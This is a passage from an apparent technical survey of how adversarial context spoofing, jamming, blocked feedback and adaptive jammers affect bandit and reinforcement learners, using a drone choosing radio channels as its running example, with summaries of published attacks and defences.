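MaxMinUCB would settle on the second channel, which never works less than 40% of the time. MinWD would settle on the first channel, which is never more than 0.2 worse than the alternative. MaxMinUCB suits a drone that must keep a minimum connection, and MinWD suits one meant to deliver as many packets as possible.

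Yang and Ren assume that the learner finds out the true context at the end of each round. This keeps its records accurate, so the only remaining harm comes from choosing before it knows the truth. That harm persists, so both algorithms keep a linear regret term, equal to what the same cautious rule would lose even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. A drone could use this approach if, for example, ground radar confirmed its position just after each transmission. Without such a check, the drone would also record results under the wrong zone.

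### Tests on neural learners

Many recent contextual learners use a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, tested the AdvBandit attack on five victims in runs of 5,000 rounds. Their attacker knows much less than the one Garcelon and colleagues studied. It sees the true contexts and the victim's choices, but not the rewards or the network's internals, and it builds its own model of the victim from those observations. The attacker is also a bandit learner, and it learns by trial how to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection.

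The data came from Yelp (business reviews), MovieLens and Disin, a fake-news dataset. On Yelp, the share of attacks that succeeded was as follows:

| Victim | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Optimistic | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | Optimistic | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS | Randomising | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | Built to resist attacks | 58.2% |
| R-NeuralUCB | Built to resist attacks | 53.4% |

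The learners designed to resist attacks did better, but more than half of the attacks on them still succeeded. Randomising also helped, though far less than it helped LinTS on simulated data.

In the standard test, with 200 attacks, R-NeuralUCB's regret averaged 673 across the three datasets. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper's analysis assumes, the attacked rounds account for at most 200 of that, so at least 473 came from rounds with true contexts. Some of this regret would occur even without attacks, and some may come from lasting errors the attacks caused, but the two can't be separated using the total alone.

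### Reinforcement learners and planned deception

Because a reinforcement learner's actions change the state it faces next, an attacker can plan ahead. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary planning problem, of the kind usually modeled as a Markov decision process. In this model, an action taken in a given state brings a reward and leads, with certain probabilities, to a new state.

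In the attacker's decision problem, the state includes the victim's true situation, the action is the observation the attacker shows the victim, and the reward is whatever the attacker wants, such as the victim's losses. The victim's policy is part of the attacker's environment. If a drone always turns left when it sees a certain position, the attacker can make it turn left by showing it that position. The attacker may accept a small effect now to lead the victim somewhere a later mistake will do more harm.

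Standard methods solve the attacker's problem in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the environment. An attacker who does not know the environment or the victim's policy can learn a good attack from repeated encounters. Defence is much harder. When the attacker can falsify observations, the victim has to choose its actions without knowing its true state. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence in this setting is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. When the attacker can falsify only states, actions and rewards, efficient methods can compute the best defence that relies on the current state alone.

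The result on attacks depends on the victim's policy staying fixed. If the victim kept learning, its next action would depend on its whole history, and the attacker would have to plan for changes in that history too. This would make an optimal attack harder to compute, but the damage could outlast the attack.

One defence for reinforcement learners resembles Yang and Ren's. The victim keeps a list of every true state that fits its observations and actions so far, then takes the action with the best worst case over that list. Earlier work used this reasoning both to train the victim and to choose its actions afterwards. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) separated these two uses, using two versions of a grid-navigation task and CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart.

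Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule to choose actions. Cautious training added a smaller gain on the simpler grid and no measurable gain on the other. A victim that trained under attack but acted normally afterward did about as badly as standard Q-learning. The cautious rule has to search its list of possible states before every decision, so the extra computation is hard to avoid. On the simpler grid, the rule was also too cautious when nobody was attacking, because the list rarely narrowed to a single state.

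These victims trained on the true states and stopped learning before the test. A drone that learns in flight has no such period of reliable information, so it would have to update its estimates from the same doubtful observations it acts on.

The problem persists in agents built in other ways. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which leading agents trained for robustness still failed under some changes to their observations. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) examines agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. A small change to the observation can shift the model's internal representation towards a different state, so the agent plans from a situation it is not in.

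### Why several sensors are usually better than one

The attackers in these studies can often alter observations directly, and some know every detail of the victim. Spoofing a drone's satellite position requires less access. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) notes that spoofing acts on the navigation signal, so the attacker doesn't need access to the drone's trained policy.

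In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) found that false positions could defeat a trained policy that steers a drone around obstacles. The policy uses depth-camera images and the distance and direction to the destination, which depend on the reported position. A false position can therefore change the drone's course even when the camera shows the obstacle correctly. The attack also worked when the policy got its position from an autopilot that combined several sensors and rejected implausible readings.

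Combining sensors should make spoofing harder, because a false satellite position has to compete with true readings from other instruments. Self-driving cars commonly combine satellite navigation with motion sensors and LiDAR, which measures surroundings with laser pulses and matches them to a map. The usual method is a Kalman filter. It predicts the car's new position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with each measurement:

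new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K depends on the filter's estimate of how uncertain its prediction is. If that uncertainty is low and K is 0.2, a satellite position that is 1 metre off moves the estimate by 20 cm. If the uncertainty is high and K is 0.8, the same error moves the estimate by 80 cm. Most systems also discard measurements that are too far from the prediction, but they accept larger deviations when the uncertainty is higher.

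In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) examined the filter that estimates the car's position in Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system then used in taxis in China. They first searched for the spoofing that would cause the largest error at different points in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases, this spoofing moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm, too little to take the car off the road. In a few cases, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres.

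Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. It occurred when sensor noise and the filter's inaccuracies had made its position estimate relatively uncertain. The filter then gave the false signal a large weight, and its next prediction started from the resulting error. The false signal therefore matched the filter's predictions more closely, and the true readings less closely, until the filter began to reject the other sensors.

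They built an attack, FusionRipper, around these moments and tested it on six recordings of real drives. With the best settings for each recording, two-minute attacks took the car off the road at least 97% of the time and put it on the wrong side of the road at least 91.3% of the time. With settings chosen in advance, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker also had to track the car's true position accurately. The results describe software from 2020, so they are poor evidence of how often such an attack would succeed now.

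Researchers have done little to test how far the problem extends. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against how self-driving cars perceive their surroundings. Most of the studies dealt with a single type of sensor, and only a few examined the step that combines data from different sensors. The review also found that the studies relied too much on short trials and included too little testing in real conditions. In its own simulation, coordinated false signals to two sensors created an obstacle that did not exist, so agreement between sensors is weak evidence when one attacker can reach both. The review excludes drones, which often have simpler sensors.

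### False positions that spread through a swarm

Drones in a swarm tell one another where they are, so one drone's false position becomes part of every neighbour's context. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated swarms in which an attacker shifted one drone's reported position by 5 or 10 metres. Many detectors ignore errors that small because ordinary satellite navigation can be equally inaccurate.

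A drone with an accurate position changed course to keep formation with the spoofed drone and hit an obstacle. The spoofed drone did not crash. The controller has to balance keeping formation against avoiding collisions, and the false position upset that balance.

Yao and colleagues wrote two programs that search for such weaknesses before a mission. Under a widely cited control algorithm, the first program found a weakness in 48.8% of simulated missions, ranging from 21% for five drones with a 5-metre shift to 74% for 15 drones with a 10-metre shift. It found none under a second algorithm. The second program, an improved version, found weaknesses in 60.2% of missions under the first algorithm and 86.5% under the second. A real attacker would have to know a good deal about the mission to exploit one of these weaknesses. No collisions occurred without an attack.

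People designed the swarm's control rules by hand, and these did not change during the mission. Apollo's filter also follows fixed rules, although an error in one estimate carries over to the next. The physical-sensor studies therefore measure wrong actions, but not what a learner would wrongly learn from false data. In a swarm of learners, even drones with accurate positions would record their results alongside a neighbour's false position, so spoofing one receiver could put errors in the whole swarm's records.

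## What does a learner lose when its feedback is blocked?

Blocking feedback does little harm if reports are lost at random and the learner allows for the missing ones. An attacker who chooses which reports to block can do much more damage, especially if the learner mistakes a missing report for a failure.

### Packets, acknowledgements and commands

"Jamming" can refer to three events. If the attacker blocks the drone's packet, the action fails and earns no reward. If the attacker blocks the acknowledgement, the packet has already arrived and only the report is missing. If the learner runs on a ground station instead of on the drone, the attacker can also block the command that sets the drone's channel.

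The first two events look the same to the drone, which records 0 whenever no acknowledgement comes, so a lost acknowledgement is an unmarked loss. A loss is marked if the drone can tell that it occurred, for example because its receiver detects the jamming. The drone could also tell if the ground station sent a report in every slot, including after failures, because silence could then only mean a lost report.

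Suppose an attacker can jam 500 slots and, starting with the first slot, jams the first channel whenever the drone uses it. The drone runs UCB1 and skips the update after a marked loss. The table compares its deliveries over 10,000 slots with those of an unjammed drone that always uses the first channel.

| Blocked signal | Packets lost if unmarked | Packets lost if marked |
|---|---|---|
| Packet | At least 2,000 | 400, plus the ordinary cost of learning |
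| Acknowledgement | At least 1,990 | Only the ordinary cost of learning |

The drone ordinarily loses at most 952 packets to learning. When losses are unmarked, about 51 recorded failures are enough to drive UCB1 off the first channel, so the attacker needs only about 51 of its 500 jams. When losses are marked, the drone skips those updates and every channel's score stays essentially unchanged, so it keeps using the first channel until the attacker runs out of jams. If the attacker blocks only acknowledgements, packets still get through in the blocked slots at the usual rate.

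When the attacker blocks the packets themselves, skipping the update makes sense only if the jamming will soon stop. If the attacker can jam without limit, the drone would stay on a jammed channel for the whole run. It would do better to count the failures and switch channels, though a jammer that learns might follow it.

### When silence counts as failure

When a lost acknowledgement isn't marked as lost, it has the same effect on the learner as a forged failure. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023) studies a similar attacker, who sees each result and can report only 0 or 1 to the learner. A jammer can only turn a 1 into a 0, but that is enough for the paper's attack on UCB1.

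Unmarked losses do much less harm when they affect all channels equally. If 5% of acknowledgements disappear at random, the drone's five averages fall to 0.76, 0.57, 0.475, 0.38 and 0.285. Their order stays the same, but the gaps shrink by 5%, which raises UCB1's regret bound by about 11%. An attacker who leaves the second channel alone has to block more than a quarter of the first channel's successes to make the first look worse than the second in the long run. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) describes the same problem for late results. The learner cannot distinguish a true zero from a result that has not arrived, and each arm's apparent reward shrinks by a factor that may differ between arms.

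Like other attacks that use false feedback, this one has to start early. After 4,000 ordinary uses of the first channel, 500 unmarked losses would lower its average only to 0.71.

Each blocked acknowledgement changes one reward by at most 1, so J blocked acknowledgements use at most J units of the corruption budget C. The wider margins that protect a learner against a known budget therefore also protect it against blocking. With 500 acknowledgements blocked over a million slots, these margins limit the drone's regret to about 39,300 packets, compared with about 200,000 for UCB1.

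Some real devices learn from acknowledgements in this way. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes a 2019 trial in Rennes, France, in which a low-power radio used UCB to choose among three channels. The server acknowledged only successful transmissions. After 129 transmissions, the device was already doing twice as well as random channel choice. Nobody attacked the device, but in such a design a jammed acknowledgement would look like a failed transmission.

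### When the learner knows a report is missing

A learner can discard the rounds with missing reports if reports go missing at random and it can tell which ones are missing. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) proves that regret is then of order √(KT/γ), up to a logarithmic factor, where γ is the share of results that the learner sees. No algorithm can do much better. If 5% of reports go missing, this bound is less than 3% higher than with none missing. Bounds that depend on the gaps between arms, such as the drone's 952, increase by about 5%.

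An attacker who blocks reports from a chosen channel can do more damage than random loss. UCB1 repeats its last choice after a marked loss, so blocking reports from the best channel gains the attacker nothing. The attacker does the most damage by blocking reports from the fifth channel, where each repeated slot adds 0.5 packets to the drone's regret. With 500 jams, this adds at most 250 packets, provided that the attacker cannot tell successes from failures before blocking them, so that the reports that get through are still a fair sample.

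Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) found a similar asymmetry in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*. Standard elimination plays all remaining arms equally often, so if reports from the best arm are scarce, it has to keep playing the others while it waits. Their phased version stops playing an arm once it has enough reports and continues with the rest, so when the best arm's reports are missing, the extra plays go to that arm. In a simulation where the learner received only 10% of the results from the best of ten arms and all the results from the others, the phased version collected more reward than standard elimination.

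Marked losses become misleading when they depend on the situation. Suppose the first channel works 95% of the time near the ground station, where the drone spends three-quarters of its slots, and 35% of the time farther away, for an overall success rate of 80%. If an attacker blocks 90% of the reports from nearby slots, the success rate among the reports that arrive is only 49%, and the second channel looks better. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that any learner that ignores a side variable like location can have linear regret, even though it knows which reports are missing.

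The learner can correct for this by calculating a separate average for each situation and weighting each average by how often that situation occurs. The drone would weight 95% and 35% three to one and get back to 80%. In simulations with ten arms and 100,000 rounds, a learner that used this correction had much lower regret than ordinary UCB, whose regret grew almost linearly.

### When the attacker blocks only successes

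Lost reports do the most damage when the loss depends on the result. Suppose the ground station reports both successes and failures, and the attacker can tell them apart and blocks only the first channel's successes. The drone detects that reports are missing and skips those updates, but every report it receives from that channel is a failure. The channel averages four successes for each failure, so the attacker has to block about 204 reports before the drone records 51 failures and moves to another channel. If missing reports were not marked, 41 blocked successes would be enough. Marking them means the attacker needs about five times as many jams, but 500 jams would still be enough.

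Lancewicki and colleagues' cautious learner allows for the worst by counting every missing result as a 1 in an arm's upper limit and as a 0 in its lower limit. It drops an arm only when that arm's upper limit falls below another arm's lower limit, so missing reports cannot make it drop the best arm. In their experiment, reports of successes on the best arm and failures on the other two arms arrived 5,000 rounds late. Ordinary elimination dropped the best arm, and UCB favoured the inferior arms early on and never made up the loss.

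This caution can lose many packets. If an attacker blocks 500 of the first channel's successes, the drone has to use that channel more than 2,500 times before its pessimistic average exceeds 0.6. By a rough calculation, the drone would lose about 2,400 packets in 10,000 slots, which is more than it would lose by using the second channel throughout. The caution helps in longer runs, because the drone keeps the first channel and the 500 missing reports matter less and less. The guarantee also requires that the share of each channel's reports that goes missing permanently be no more than about a quarter of the gap between the channels' success rates. For the drone's first two channels, that is 5% of each channel's reports.

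Mahrooghi and colleagues can sometimes correct for lost reports when the loss depends on the result, but they need a side variable that is informative about the result and has no separate effect on whether the report gets through. Signal strength might work if the losses were accidental. An attacker who also measured signal strength could use it to choose what to block, which would invalidate the correction.

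### Commands that never arrive

If the learner is on the ground and a command fails to reach the drone, the drone still has to use some channel. The learner then receives a genuine result but may credit it to the wrong arm. *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (Hanna, Karakas and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a device that keeps using the arm in the last command it received. Each command is lost independently with probability ε, and the learner does not know which commands were lost.

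The number of packets lost depends on what the drone does when it misses a command. If it picked a channel at random each time, a 5% command loss rate would make it lose about 140 packets in 10,000 slots even after the learner had found the best channel, and this number would grow in proportion to the horizon. A drone that keeps to its last command loses no packets this way at that stage, because the last command was already for the best channel.

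The remaining problem is to credit results to the right arm while the learner is still exploring. The simplest method works with any bandit algorithm:

1. The algorithm picks an arm.
2. The learner sends that command α times in a row, where α is 2 ln T / ln(1/ε), rounded up.
3. It ignores all the rewards except the last, which it credits to the arm.

The learner can trust the last reward if at least one of the α commands arrived. For the drone, with 10,000 slots and a loss rate of 5%, α is 7. The chance that random loss blocks seven commands in a row is less than one in a billion.

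However, the algorithm can choose an arm only once every α slots. Hanna and colleagues show that in the worst case this multiplies regret by a factor of order 1/√(1 − ε), which is negligible at a 5% loss rate but about 10 at 99%. They therefore also designed an elimination algorithm that switches arms less often. It plays each arm 4α times in the first batch and quadruples that number with each later batch. It discards the first half of each arm's results because the right command has almost certainly arrived by the second half.

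The regret of this algorithm is of order √(KT) + K/(1 − ε), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a better order. The second term arises because the learner may have to try all K arms if only one gives any reward, and each command takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average to get through. For the drone, the first term is about 224 and the second is about 5 at a 5% loss rate. The second term exceeds the first only when the loss rate is above about 98%.

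Treating misdirected results as corrupted rewards would give much weaker guarantees. C would grow in proportion to εT, and so would the regret bounds of algorithms designed for false rewards. The repetition method gives stronger guarantees because it uses the fact that the rewards are genuine and only their labels are wrong.

#### Does it help to know which commands were lost?

Karakas, Hanna and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* that telling the learner whether each command arrived does not improve the order of the worst-case regret. This feedback lets the learner credit every result to the right arm, but it still cannot test an arm until a command for that arm gets through.

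Knowing whether a command has arrived makes the algorithm simpler and faster. The learner repeats a command until it learns that one arrived, then starts collecting results, and it doesn't need to know the loss rate. With a million rounds and a loss rate of 95%, a command takes 20 attempts on average to arrive, while the formula for repeating commands without this information requires 539. In simulations with 50 arms and loss rates of 50%, 90% and 95%, the new method had lower regret than the earlier elimination algorithm, and its advantage grew with the loss rate.

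Some devices cannot or should not confirm that they received a command. *Multi-Agent Bandit Learning through Heterogeneous Action Erasure Channels* (Hanna, Karakas and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of medical micro-robots, which have very limited communications, and military robots, which might reveal their position by replying. In its setting, one learner commands many such devices over links with different loss rates. Algorithms that ignore the losses can have linear regret. The proposed algorithm repeats commands more often on the worse links and schedules the work so that these links do not delay the others.

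#### When an attacker picks the commands to block

All these guarantees assume that losses are random and independent. At a 5% loss rate, seven losses in a row almost never happen by chance, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. With 500 jams, the attacker could cause 71 such runs and plant 71 misleading results in the learner's records while keeping the overall loss rate at 5%.

The attacker could also wait until the learner tries the fifth channel and then block the next 500 commands. The drone would be stuck on its worst channel and lose about 250 packets. If the learner detected the blocked commands, it would attribute all those results to the fifth channel and could recover as soon as a command got through. Otherwise, it would attribute the poor results to whichever channels it had selected.

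Blocking commands is still a limited attack, because it can only leave the drone on a channel it is already using. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who can replace the command. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker substitutes the arm that seems worst. Every arm but the target then looks as bad as the worst one, so UCB settles on the target after a number of substitutions that grows only with ln T. The attack works for any target except the worst arm. A learner that knows an upper limit A on the number of substitutions can widen its margins and keep regret to the order of A or ln T, whichever is larger.

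There is very little theory about attackers who can only choose which feedback or commands to block. In 2025, Karakas and colleagues listed command losses chosen by an attacker as an open question. The results on false rewards cover unmarked losses of acknowledgements, but they probably overstate the danger when losses are marked, because they assume an attacker who can do much more than block.

### Deliberate collisions between learners

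Researchers have more often studied blocking chosen by an attacker in networks where several learners share channels. In the usual model, two radios that transmit on the same channel in the same slot both get a reward of 0. Without an attacker, the N learners should spread out over the N best channels. An attacker can disrupt this by deliberately colliding with them.

Many multi-player bandit algorithms are fragile because the learners communicate through collisions. One learner sends a 1 by transmitting on another's channel and a 0 by staying away, so an attacker can forge a 1 by causing a collision. *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a number of collisions that grows roughly with ln T is enough to cause linear regret in six existing algorithms.

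Their own algorithm, RESYNC, divides the run into long epochs and works as follows:

1. The learners move through the channels in a staggered order, so that they never collide with one another while they are in step. A learner discards any result that involves a collision.
2. They use deliberate collisions to tell one another whether anyone needs to explore again. A collision means "restart".
3. If nobody needs to restart, they spend the next epoch rotating among the N best channels.
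4. If some learners are exploring while others are not, the explorers signal by collision at the end of the epoch, and all of them explore together in the next one.

An attacker can forge a "restart" message but cannot cancel one, because collisions cannot be undone. Interference can therefore waste time and put the learners out of sync, but they resynchronize one epoch later.

Regret is at most of order J(N² + K ln(K²T)/Δ²), where J is the number of slots in which the attacker collides with a learner and Δ is the difference in average reward between the worst channel the learners should use and the best one they should leave alone. No algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to J. An attacker who picks a channel at random and occupies it for J slots has an N/K chance of hitting one of the best N of the K channels, so every algorithm can suffer regret of order NJ/K.

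Both bounds grow linearly with J, but they can be very far apart. Suppose three drones share the five channels for a million slots, with Δ = 0.1. With the constants in the paper, each epoch lasts about 71,000 slots, and a single collision during exploration makes all three drones repeat the epoch. An attacker could keep them exploring for the entire run with 14 well-timed collisions, and they would lose about 340,000 of the 1.9 million packets they could have delivered. That is a loss of roughly 24,000 packets per collision, while the argument for the lower bound guarantees a loss of only 0.06.

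Marking helps here too, because an attacker can't forge messages if the learners can tell its collisions from their own. Mahesh and colleagues designed a second version, RESYNC2, for this case. Its exploration epochs last only 2K slots, or ten for the drones, so one collision during exploration spoils ten slots instead of 71,000. RESYNC2 also works without being given the number of learners in advance, although both versions require Δ or a lower limit on it.

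#### Learners with different rewards

RESYNC assumes that each channel is equally good for every learner, which is unlikely if the learners are in different places. *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) removes this assumption, so the learners have to find the assignment of channels that gives the highest total reward. They explore in a fixed order, try assignments until they settle on one, and then use it for a period that doubles each time they repeat these steps.

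Regret is the sum of a term that grows only slightly faster than ln T and a term proportional to W, the number of slots in which the attacker jams at least one channel. W can be much larger than J because it includes slots in which the attacker jams only unused channels.

The method requires the learners to exchange one-bit messages in about ln T slots, and the attacker must be unable to interfere with these messages. Each channel must have some chance of being free from attack in every slot. While exploring, the learners treat every reward of 0 as a sign of jamming and discard it. That works for data rates, which are rarely exactly zero. It would fail for the drone's acknowledgements, because a packet lost for ordinary reasons also gives a 0, and discarding those 0s would make every channel appear to work perfectly.

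#### Jammers and selfish users

Protection against jammers can also leave learners open to exploitation. In *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (2020), Boursier and Perchet consider a user who wants the best channel for itself and occupies it in every slot. If the other learners see only their own rewards, a channel that someone always occupies looks exactly like one that never works. A learner with sublinear regret has to abandon a channel that never works, so it also has to leave the best channel to the selfish user. To discourage such users, the learners would have to keep colliding with them, which would waste the learners' own transmissions if the other user were a jammer.

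## Can a learner keep up with a jammer that adapts?

A learner can limit its losses to an adaptive jammer by choosing channels at random, and it can do much better if the jammer reacts by a simple, fixed rule. Most guarantees have little bearing on a jammer that keeps learning, partly because ordinary regret is calculated as if the jammer would have done the same thing whatever the learner did.

### Regret against an opponent who reacts

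Suppose a jammer can detect packets only on the drone's first channel. Whenever it detects one, it blocks all five channels in the next slot. A drone that always uses the first channel gets at most one packet through in 10,000 slots. The drone's ordinary regret is still zero, because the jammer blocked the other four channels in the same slots. If the drone had used the second channel from the start, the jammer would have detected nothing, and about 6,000 packets would have arrived.

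In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed a measure that counts this loss, called policy regret. Let r_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the reward in round t, which may depend on every choice so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total reward with the sum of r_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y), where y is the best fixed arm and the opponent still reacts to the learner's actual choices. Policy regret compares it with the sum of r_t(y, …, y), the total reward from playing y in every round. In the example, the policy regret is about 6,000.

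No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, a jammer might block every later packet if the drone sends its first one on the fifth channel, and otherwise never interfere. A drone that picks its first channel at random triggers the blocking one time in five, and so loses 1,600 packets on average. If the drone avoids starting on the fifth channel, a different jammer can apply the same rule to a channel where it does start.

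Arora and colleagues also describe an opponent that copies Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss to Exp3's current probability of playing it. Exp3 drifts towards choosing arms uniformly, so with five arms it loses about 0.2 per round indefinitely. A learner that stayed on one arm would lose less and less, because the opponent's copy of Exp3 would keep recording losses on that arm and lowering its probability.

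Learning is possible if the opponent's reaction depends only on the learner's choices in the current round and the previous m rounds. The learner can then hold each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and treat the batch's average reward as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent reacts as it would to a learner that had always made that choice. If the learner's algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds without batching, its policy regret with batching is at most τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ over T rounds. For Exp3, the best batch length grows as T^⅓ and the bound as T^⅔.

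With a million slots, the drone's best batch length against a jammer that remembers one slot is about 41. The bound is then about 72,000 packets, nearly ten times Exp3's bound on ordinary regret. If the jammer remembers ten slots and the batch length stays the same, the bound rises to about 292,000.

But a drone can have low policy regret against fixed channels and still deliver few packets. Suppose a jammer always blocks the channel the drone used in the previous slot. A drone that holds each channel for a batch of 41 slots delivers at most one packet per batch. Staying on any fixed channel would do no better, so the drone's policy regret is negligible, even though alternating between the first two channels would deliver 70% of its packets.

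*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) compares the learner with a stronger set of policies. The game runs in episodes, and these policies can react to what happens within an episode and could include hopping patterns. Policy regret grows only as √T, where T is now the number of episodes, and no algorithm can improve on that rate.

The algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes, and the maximum length of a stretch doubles each time. It ends a stretch early if the data contradict its model of the opponent. It therefore changes policy rarely, and the opponent's memory adds a term that grows only with ln T. This result requires that the opponent react by a fixed rule with limited memory, that a small change in the learner's policy produce only a small change in the response, and that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden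 state. An extension covers memory that fades geometrically, so a jammer that steadily discounts old data might qualify, but one that averages over everything it has seen would not.

### How jammers learn

A jammer faces a bandit problem of its own. In *Jamming Bandits* (Amuru, Tekin and colleagues, 2014), the jammer chooses a type of signal, a power level and the share of time it transmits. Power and transmission time are continuous, so it cannot try every value. The paper proves that nearby values have similar effects, so what the jammer learns about one setting also applies to its neighbours. Its reward is the amount by which the error rate it causes exceeds a set target, divided by the power it uses.

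The jammer measures the victim's error rate from the acknowledgements that pass between receiver and transmitter. It can therefore learn which attack works from the same messages a drone uses to learn which channel works. If the acknowledgements were hidden, this version of the jammer would lose its reward signal. Amuru and colleagues prove that the jammer's regret is sublinear against a victim with fixed settings, and they also study victims that adapt.

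Other attackers imitate a licensed user. In some frequency bands, other radios may transmit only when the licensed users are silent. An attacker who fakes a licensed user's signal makes these radios leave a free channel, so this spoofing has the effect of jamming. Dabaghchian, Alipour-Fanid and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Randomized Feedback Graphs for Optimal PUE Attacks*, point out that the attacker cannot tell from a silent channel whether the false signal drove a radio away or nobody wanted to use the channel.

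They studied two ways around this:

- If the attacker can either attack or listen in a slot, it has to give up some attacks to find out where the radios are. Its regret grows as T^⅔.
- If it can attack one channel and then listen to another within the same slot, its regret grows only as √T. It picks the second channel at random, so over time it samples them all.

Over a million slots, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000 before constants and logarithms. Listening to more channels helps much less, since four observations per slot give only half the regret of one. In simulations, regret stayed below the theoretical limit even when the victim was also a learner. However, this was ordinary regret, which ignores how the victim would have reacted to a different strategy, so Dabaghchian and colleagues did not establish whether another strategy would have done more harm.

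### Random hopping as a safe minimum

Ordinary regret gives the drone some protection against all these jammers if they block one channel per slot and pick it before they know which channel the drone has chosen. If the drone uses its first three channels with probabilities of about 25%, 34% and 41%, it delivers at least 0.407 packets per slot on average, whichever channel the jammer blocks. It uses the best channel least because the jammer would gain most by blocking that one.

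A drone running Exp3 doesn't know these probabilities, but its regret bound guarantees nearly the same minimum. Against the jammer's actual choices, some fixed channel must deliver at least as many packets as the random mixture, and Exp3 falls short of the best fixed channel by at most about 750 packets. The drone therefore delivers at least about 3,300 of 10,000 packets, even if the jammer learns from every past slot.

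That is less than half of the 7,000 packets the drone could deliver by alternating channels against the jammer that always blocks the channel the drone last used. The learner has to model such a jammer's behaviour to exploit it, and the model may be wrong.

### Predicting the jammer

*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to radar. Each radar pulse has four parts, and each part uses one of three frequencies, giving 81 combinations. Exp3 learns only from the result of the combination it used. The paper's first method also identifies the frequencies the jammer used, then calculates how each of the 81 combinations would have done. This removes a factor of √81, or 9, from the order of the regret bound.

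The second method assumes that the jammer follows a fixed rule based on the last k rounds. It estimates that rule from past behaviour and learns a separate strategy for each recent history. Its regret over N pulses is at most

2√((σ² + 1) × N × |H| × ln 81),

where σ² allows for error in measuring signal strengths and |H| is the number of possible histories. |H| grows exponentially with k. If the jammer has the same 81 options as the radar, there are 6,561 histories for a memory of one round and about 43 million for two. Even with σ at zero, the second case needs about 760 million pulses before the bound falls below the maximum possible loss. At the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses per second, that would take nearly nine days.

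The method learned far faster in simulation. The table shows roughly how many pulses each learner needed to keep the signal twice as strong as noise and interference combined, averaged over 1,000 trials. The last two jammers reacted to the radar's two most recent pulses.

| Learner | Jammer with fixed probabilities | Deterministic reacting jammer | Partly random reacting jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
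| Exp3 | 9,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Deep Q-network | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| First method | 1,500 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Second method | 8 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

At 1,000 pulses per second, 2,200 pulses take about two seconds and 1.2 million take 20 minutes. The second method could have encountered only a tiny share of the 43 million histories in that time, so the radar and jammer probably settled into a few recurring patterns. A jammer that kept changing its rule would remove this advantage.

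Liu and colleagues measure "universal regret", which compares the radar with the best choice in each round. Unlike policy regret, it takes the jammer's moves as given. Against the jammer that monitors only the first channel, a drone with zero universal regret would use that channel whenever it was free, then find every channel blocked in the next slot. It would average at most 0.4 packets per slot, while a drone that stayed on the second channel would average 0.6.

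#### Jammers that predict the learner

A learner that settles on the best channels becomes easier to predict. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) presents a method that balances a channel's quality against the risk of meeting the jammer there. One component learns a single model for all conditions, another learns separate models for different conditions, and a master algorithm related to Tsallis-INF sets the weight given to each.

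The main simulation had 12 channels, 10,000 slots and a jammer that blocked one channel per slot. Against the most dangerous jammer tested, the single-model learner delivered 3.238 megabits per second and chose the jammed channel in 17.2% of slots. The new method delivered 3.236 megabits per second and chose the jammed channel in 13.4% of slots. A cautious version, which limits the predicted risk in every slot, reduced this to 10.8% and kept 95.9% of the new method's throughput. Uniformly random hopping would choose the jammed channel in 8.3% of slots, but would use poor channels as often as good ones.

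Without the risk limit, most of the improvement came from using the separate models, which on their own delivered 3.239 megabits per second and met the jammer in 13.3% of slots. The master algorithm was more useful when conditions varied. It captured 95.5% of the separate models' advantage where they worked better and avoided 77.7% of their disadvantage where they worked worse.

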